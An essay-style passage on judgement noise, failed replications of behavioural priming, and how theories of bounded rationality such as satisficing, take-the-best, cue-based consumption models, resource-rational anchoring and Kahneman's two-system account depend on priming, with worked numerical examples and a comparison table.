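Suppose a parole judge's sleep is one of 400 cues that each account for one four-hundredth of the variation in her impressions. In borderline cases, she grants parole about 52 per cent of the time after a good night and 48 per cent after a bad one, so predicting her rulings from her sleep would be right only 52 per cent of the time. A researcher who recorded how she slept would need about 4,900 rulings on equally borderline cases to detect that difference with 80 per cent power, more than four times as many as in the original parole study. Because each effect is so small, all 400 fit easily within the mathematical limit on how many large effects can coexist.

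Some occasion noise may have no outside cause. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein point out that memory and attention fluctuate from moment to moment even when nothing in the surroundings changes.

### Judging the same case twice

*Noise* uses the findings on parole and temperature as examples, so some of its evidence is now much weaker than it seemed. The best evidence for occasion noise comes from giving people the same case twice, which reveals inconsistency without anyone having to identify the cause. That evidence does not depend on the parole and temperature findings.

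In a 2007 study by Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen, seven software professionals estimated how long 60 programming tasks would take, without being told that six of the tasks appeared twice. Their two estimates for the same task differed by 71 per cent on average. In a larger 2012 study, 72 fingerprint examiners re-examined pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier, and changed roughly one in ten of their decisions that two prints did or did not match.

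In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. Some guessed again immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the improvement was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. This suggests that part of the error in each guess was temporary.

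Such variation may come partly from the preceding case. In the experiments reported in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), people decided some legal cases differently depending on which case they had seen first. The second decision sometimes moved towards the first and sometimes away from it, and usually only one case in the pair was affected. Unlike the weather or a sports result, however, an earlier case can be relevant to the decision, because people may reasonably want to treat similar cases alike.

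Court records give less direct evidence, because no two real cases are identical. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched similar cases among 22,361 bail decisions in the Houston area. The same magistrate reached the same outcome in similar cases 76 per cent of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. These figures suggest that which magistrate hears a case matters more than when it is heard, although they depend on which cases are compared. Magistrates refused release on a personal bond, which requires no cash bail, in 82.5 per cent of all the cases, so two decisions picked at random would agree about 71 per cent of the time.

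The remaining 24 per cent is not all occasion noise either. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of decisions that no simple rule could predict. Each involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked.

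## Which theories of bounded rationality depend on priming?

People with limited time and information may respond to factors that would not affect an ideal reasoner. Whether the failed replications of behavioural priming damage a theory of bounded rationality depends on which of these factors the theory requires.

A patient deciding whether to have an operation may be more willing if the surgeon tells her that 90 per cent of patients survive than if he tells her that 10 per cent die. Her decision then depends on how he describes the options. The hospital's name may also act as a relevant cue by reminding her of a neighbour who recovered well there. If words about old age in a waiting-room crossword changed her decision, she would be responding to an irrelevant cue, and only this would be behavioural priming.

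| Theory | Core claim | What it needs from cues | If behavioural priming is close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | People take the first option that is good enough | People notice the features of each option they examine | Nothing changes |
| Ecological rationality | Simple rules work well in environments that suit them | Some cues predict the right answer | Nothing changes |
| Heuristics and biases | Mental shortcuts cause predictable errors | Descriptions and memories affect judgement | A few examples go |
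| Constructed preferences | People often work out what they want only when asked | Descriptions, questions and memories affect the answer | The broadest version loses support |
| Cue-based economic models | Cues bring back experiences or cravings | People have learned to connect the cue with the product | Nothing changes for learned cues |
| Resource-rational analysis | People stop thinking when more accuracy is not worth the time | People have a starting point for their estimate | Nothing changes |
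| Two-system account | Some thinking is fast and automatic, and some is slow and deliberate | Ideas bring related ideas to mind; in its broader form, stray cues also steer conduct | The claims about conduct lose their main support |

### Good enough options and useful cues

Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, objected that economists credited people with impossible powers of calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes one of his examples, chess. To find the best move by working through the whole game, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon proposed that people instead satisfice, meaning that they set an aspiration level, the least they would accept, and take the first option that reaches it.

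Suppose a woman selling her house will accept any offer of at least £300,000. She receives offers of £285,000, £305,000 and £330,000, in that order, and takes the second. If the last two had arrived in the opposite order, she would have got £25,000 more. The arbitrary order of the offers affects the price only because she stops at the first acceptable one. No word or picture has to activate anything in her mind. A claim that words about achievement raise people's aspiration levels could be added to Simon's theory, but the theory works equally well without it.

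Gerd Gigerenzer's theory of ecological rationality also starts from simple rules, and adds that a rule can be accurate if it suits the environment. His best-known rule, take-the-best, is for choosing between two options, such as deciding which of two cities is larger:

1. Look first at the cue with the highest validity, meaning the one that most often points to the right answer when it distinguishes the options.
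2. If the cue favours one city, stop and choose that city.
3. If it does not distinguish them, go on to the next best cue, and guess if no cues are left.

For example, suppose that in each of 50 pairs of cities, only one city has a team in the top football league, and that city is the larger one in 45 of the pairs. Having a team is then a cue with a validity of 90 per cent. An irrelevant cue has a validity of about 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin, so somebody who follows the rule gains nothing by using it. Strong priming effects would therefore have been awkward for Gigerenzer, because they would have shown people responding to cues that predict nothing.

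The failed priming replications are still not evidence that people use take-the-best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that before using the rule, people would have to learn how valid each cue is and rank the cues, which may take a lot of effort. Most of the evidence for the rule's accuracy also comes from computer simulations. A person unaffected by words about old age may be no better than anyone else at ranking useful cues.

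Another of Gigerenzer's rules, the fluency heuristic, could allow an irrelevant cue to affect a choice. Under this rule, people who recognise both cities choose the one they recognise faster. Someone who had just read one city's name in an unrelated list would probably recognise it faster and might choose it for that reason. But this depends only on the well-established effect of primes on word recognition, and it could matter only when the person knows little else about the two cities.

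### Errors in using relevant information

Most people associate human irrationality with Kahneman and Tversky's research on heuristics and biases. Its central claim is that people judge by shortcuts, or heuristics, that are often useful but cause predictable errors. In most of their experiments, people made errors with information given in the problem itself.

In the taxi problem, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness to an accident says the cab was blue, and tests show that he identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 cabs, he would call 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so the probability that the cab was blue is 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent. The most common answer was 80 per cent. People relied on the witness and neglected the number of cabs of each colour, although both facts are relevant.

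Their most famous framing experiment involved a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. A later meta-analysis found that the wording explained most of the variation in choices of this kind.

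Critics have good objections to some of these findings, but not ones that involve stray cues. In another well-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Judging the second more likely is an error, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In one experiment, the share of people who made this error fell from 77 to 27 per cent when the question was about frequency instead of probability. Gigerenzer takes such results as evidence that people reason better when a problem resembles their experience. The priming replications do not settle his disagreement with Kahneman about what people do with relevant information.

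*What Comes to Mind* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2010) offers one explanation of the Linda error, based on memory. A "local thinker" judges how likely a possibility is from the few examples that come to mind. The words "bank teller" alone bring to mind a conventional person unlike Linda, while "feminist bank teller" brings to mind someone who fits her description. The cue is part of the question, so the explanation does not depend on irrelevant cues having an effect.

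Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, in *Memory and Representativeness*, tested the role of memory by showing people two groups of images with different mixtures of colours. When one group contained fewer images of a colour, people remembered more of that colour in the other group, even though that group had not changed. People also judged probabilities differently when given different cues to the same images. These effects are errors, but each cue asked people to recall the images they were judging.

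Anchoring comes closest to an exception, because the anchor can be a random number, but it works reliably only when the task makes people consider that number as a possible answer.

### Preferences that people work out when asked

Kahneman and Tversky's findings encouraged the more general idea that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than retrieving it from memory. Weber and Johnson (2009), in *Mindful Judgment and Decision Making*, review research that explains choices through attention, memory, emotion and learning, all of which could affect the preferences people construct.

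The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Asking for a price apparently drew their attention to the size of the prizes. The cause here is the method of asking, which specifies the kind of answer people must give.

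A broader version of the idea is that people build their preferences from whatever is on their minds, including things unrelated to the choice. If someone has no settled view of how much to help a stranger, seeing a picture of banknotes might determine how much they want to help. This version depended on behavioural priming, so it loses most of its support if such effects are close to zero. The narrower version is still plausible and more useful to researchers, because it limits the search for causes to the options, the question and the person's relevant memories.

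### Cues that people have learned from experience

Economists have built mathematical models of how memory influences choice. *Memory, Attention, and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2020) describes a thirsty traveller at an airport who remembers what he has paid for water before. These memories form a norm, the price that seems normal to him, and a price far above it shocks him.

Recall favours experiences that resemble the present situation. In a simple version of the model, the norm before he sees the price is

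norm = (average past price + k × average past price in this setting) / (1 + k)

where k is larger if similarity has a stronger effect on recall, or if he has bought water in more varied settings. Suppose a frequent flyer has paid $2 on average over the years but $5 at airports, and k is 2. Her norm at the airport is (2 + 10) / 3 = $4. A first-time flyer has only ordinary shops to remember, so his norm is about $2.

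Each then sees a bottle for $5. The value they place on buying it is

value = quality − norm + s × (norm − price)

where s measures how much the surprise draws their attention, and so grows with the size of the surprise. (The full model includes surprises about quality, and the price itself also brings similar prices to mind.) Suppose the water is worth $6 to both of them, so that both should buy it. If s is 0.5 for the frequent flyer's $1 surprise, the purchase seems to her to be worth 6 − 4 − 0.5 = $1.50, and she buys. If s is 1.5 for the first-time flyer's $3 surprise, it seems to him to be worth 6 − 2 − 4.5 = −$0.50, and he goes thirsty.

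The formula for the norm also implies that some cues have no effect. Suppose the shop has blue walls, and water has cost the same in blue shops as elsewhere. The average past price in this setting is $2, the same as the overall average, so the norm is (2 + 4) / 3 = $2. The colour of the walls doesn't change the norm, however strongly it reminds the traveller of other blue shops. Bordalo and colleagues conclude that researchers can ignore any part of the setting that isn't correlated with price or quality in people's experience.

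A learned cue can mislead people when it is irrelevant to the present choice. In a 1985 experiment by Richard Thaler, people on a beach would pay more for a beer from a resort than from a cheap shop, although they would drink the same beer in the same place. The resort brought high prices to mind. Similarly, people buy more convertibles on sunny days, especially in Chicago compared with Miami. One day's sunshine is a poor reason to buy a car that will last for years, but according to the model it keeps Chicago buyers from recalling the many winters they have known.

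These examples look like priming because a passing cue changes a decision, but people have learned from experience that convertibles are more fun in the sun. Immigration judges have no such experience linking heat to a weaker asylum case, and the supposed effect of temperature on their decisions disappeared when a researcher corrected the data. Students have learned to connect "Florida" and "wrinkle" with old people, but the model would apply to their walking only if they had also found that walking slowly was the better choice when such words were around.

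*A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (Laibson, 2001) relies on learning in a different way. If a cue and a product repeatedly occur together, the cue comes to increase the product's marginal utility, the satisfaction from one more unit. For example, a man who has always smoked with his coffee may ordinarily value a cigarette at £1, but at £3 when he smells coffee. If a cigarette costs £2, he smokes only with coffee, and avoiding cafés would help him quit. In the model, he is a rational chooser whose preferences change from moment to moment, so he manages the cues around him.

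*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) also assumes that experience makes people sensitive to cues, but it treats much of the resulting drug use as a mistake. The two models could support different policies, because removing a cue prevents a mistake in Bernheim and Rangel's model, whereas in Laibson's it also removes some of the pleasure. Neither model gives reason to expect that a word in a language test will affect somebody who has never learned to connect it with the product.

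### When further thought is not worth the time

According to resource-rational analysis, people make the best use of limited time and computing capacity. Thinking longer makes an estimate more accurate but has a cost, so the best plan is to choose the number of steps that minimises

total cost = cost of the expected error + number of steps × cost of each step

*Burn-in, Bias, and the Rationality of Anchoring* applies this to the tendency of estimates to stay close to an anchor. In the model, a person starts at the anchor and considers a small random change. If the new value seems more plausible, they accept it. If it seems half as plausible, they accept it half the time. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters, but long before that, the improvement from another step is too small to be worth the effort.

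The table gives a simplified example. A woman would estimate a river's length at 800 miles after long thought, but she starts from an anchor of 160 miles. Each step halves the gap between her estimate and 800. She loses one point for each mile of error and 50 points for each step.

| Steps | Estimate (miles) | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 640 | 0 | 640 |
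| 1 | 480 | 320 | 50 | 370 |
| 2 | 640 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| 3 | 720 | 80 | 150 | 230 |
| 4 | 760 | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| 5 | 780 | 20 | 250 | 270 |

She should stop after three steps, at 720 miles. A fourth step would bring her 40 miles closer but lose her 50 points. If she had started from 1,440, she would have stopped at 880 for the same reason. The anchor affects her answer even though she has made the best use of her time.

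If the penalty for each step were 200 points instead, she should stop after one, and her estimates from the two anchors would be 480 and 1,120. The estimates would then differ by half as much as the anchors, which is close to the average that Jacowitz and Kahneman found across 15 questions in 1995. A later version of the model reproduced that average, but this is weak evidence because the researchers chose the step size and penalty to fit the same data. The model also partly predicted which questions would show more anchoring, with a correlation of 0.62, which is more impressive.

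This flexibility is a problem for the claim that anchoring is rational, because almost any amount of anchoring is the best policy for some penalty on time. Researchers therefore need to vary the penalty instead of inferring it from people's errors. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys varied it in two experiments. People moved less far from the anchor when time was penalised heavily and further when errors were, whether they had been given the anchor or had thought of it themselves. However, Röseler and his colleagues found that time limits made no difference to anchoring, which counts against the model unless people would have stopped adjusting before the limit anyway.

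The resource-rational model assumes that people start from the anchor but does not explain why. Its defenders argue that when somebody asks whether a river is longer than 160 miles, the number is usually a reasonable hint. That argument does not apply to an irrelevant number, such as the one on a footballer's shirt, so it would not count against resource-rational analysis if such numbers had no effect.

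### The associative machine

The two-system account has the closest ties to priming. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman divides thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and associative, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but a little arithmetic shows that it costs 5.

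In "The Associative Machine", his chapter on priming, Kahneman used experiments to argue that ideas, emotions and actions belong to one network whose links run in both directions. Besides the slow-walking experiment, he cited a German study that tested the reverse effect. Students who had walked round a room at about a third of their normal pace were quicker to recognise words about old age. He concluded that thinking of old age makes people act old, and that "acting old would reinforce the thought of old age."

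Schimmack and colleagues list three tests from the German research, with p-values of 0.050, 0.043 and 0.018, so two of the three were barely significant. Kahneman also wrote in the chapter that reminders of death make authoritarian ideas more appealing, but Schimmack and colleagues found that the article he cited had not tested this directly. In the relevant experiment, the reminders had no general effect; they led only participants who were already highly authoritarian to reject people with different views.

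Defenders of the two-system account can reply that it does not need this chapter. Evans (2008) lists many theories that divide thinking into two kinds, and several are older than the walking experiment of 1996. For example, Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin distinguished automatic from controlled processing in 1977. The bat-and-ball error does not require a prime either. Even a severe critic seems to accept part of this reply, suggesting in the Replicability-Index review that Kahneman would probably have removed this chapter and the one before it from a second edition.

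The reply holds for the claim that people often accept the first answer that comes to mind. It also holds for much of the associative machine, because semantic priming is enough to explain why one idea brings related ideas to mind. But Kahneman also claimed that unnoticed events could prime people's actions and emotions. If behavioural priming is close to zero, that claim loses its main support, and the rest of the theory is much less surprising. System 1 may supply a quick answer to a question, but there is little reason to think that a stray word leads it to change how people walk, vote or help strangers.

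Newell and Shanks would go further and give unconscious influences no prominent role in any theory of decision making. The failed replications alone do not justify this, since people might still fail to notice the influence of something relevant. Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem knows their answer but may not know how they arrived at it. The two-system account can survive if "automatic" means quick and effortless, but it is harder to defend if the word has to mean that people could not have reported the influence.

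There are also doubts about the rest of the book. The Replicability-Index review gave failing scores to several other chapters, although some of those scores mean little because they rest on only two results. Collins (2016), in *Re-reading Kahneman’s Thinking, Fast and Slow*, disputes Kahneman's claim that the wording of a form explained why almost everyone in Austria was supposedly an organ donor, compared with 12 per cent in Germany. Countries with such high rates presume consent and never ask people to fill in the form. This error does not depend on whether priming studies replicate.

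Gigerenzer rejects the division into two systems for a different reason, which is that sorting rules this way explains little if the same rule can be either intuitive or deliberate. A baseball player catches a high ball by adjusting his speed so that his angle of gaze stays constant, usually without thinking about it. The pilots who landed on the Hudson River in 2009 used the same rule deliberately to work out that they could not reach a runway. The failed replications do not affect this objection.

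### Could people be rational after all?

If words about old age slowed people down and pictures of money made them selfish, that would be good evidence of irrationality, but the absence of these effects would not show that people are rational. Someone unaffected by primes might still choose the certain option when outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. They might also give the wrong answer to the taxi problem.

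People can be irrational by ignoring relevant things as well as by responding to irrelevant ones. American shops usually add sales tax at the till, and shoppers tend to neglect it when deciding what to buy. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that shoppers remember the shelf prices, which exclude the tax. Judgements can also vary from day to day without any identifiable cue causing the change.

Conversely, strong evidence for other cognitive biases does little to make behavioural priming more credible. Readers might think it does because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions social priming among the biases affected by the replication crisis. But framing effects are about as likely to exist whether or not behavioural priming is real, so finding them hardly changes the probability that it is. People in the disease problem had to use the descriptions of two programmes to choose between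 them, whereas a student can walk to a lift without using the word "wrinkle".
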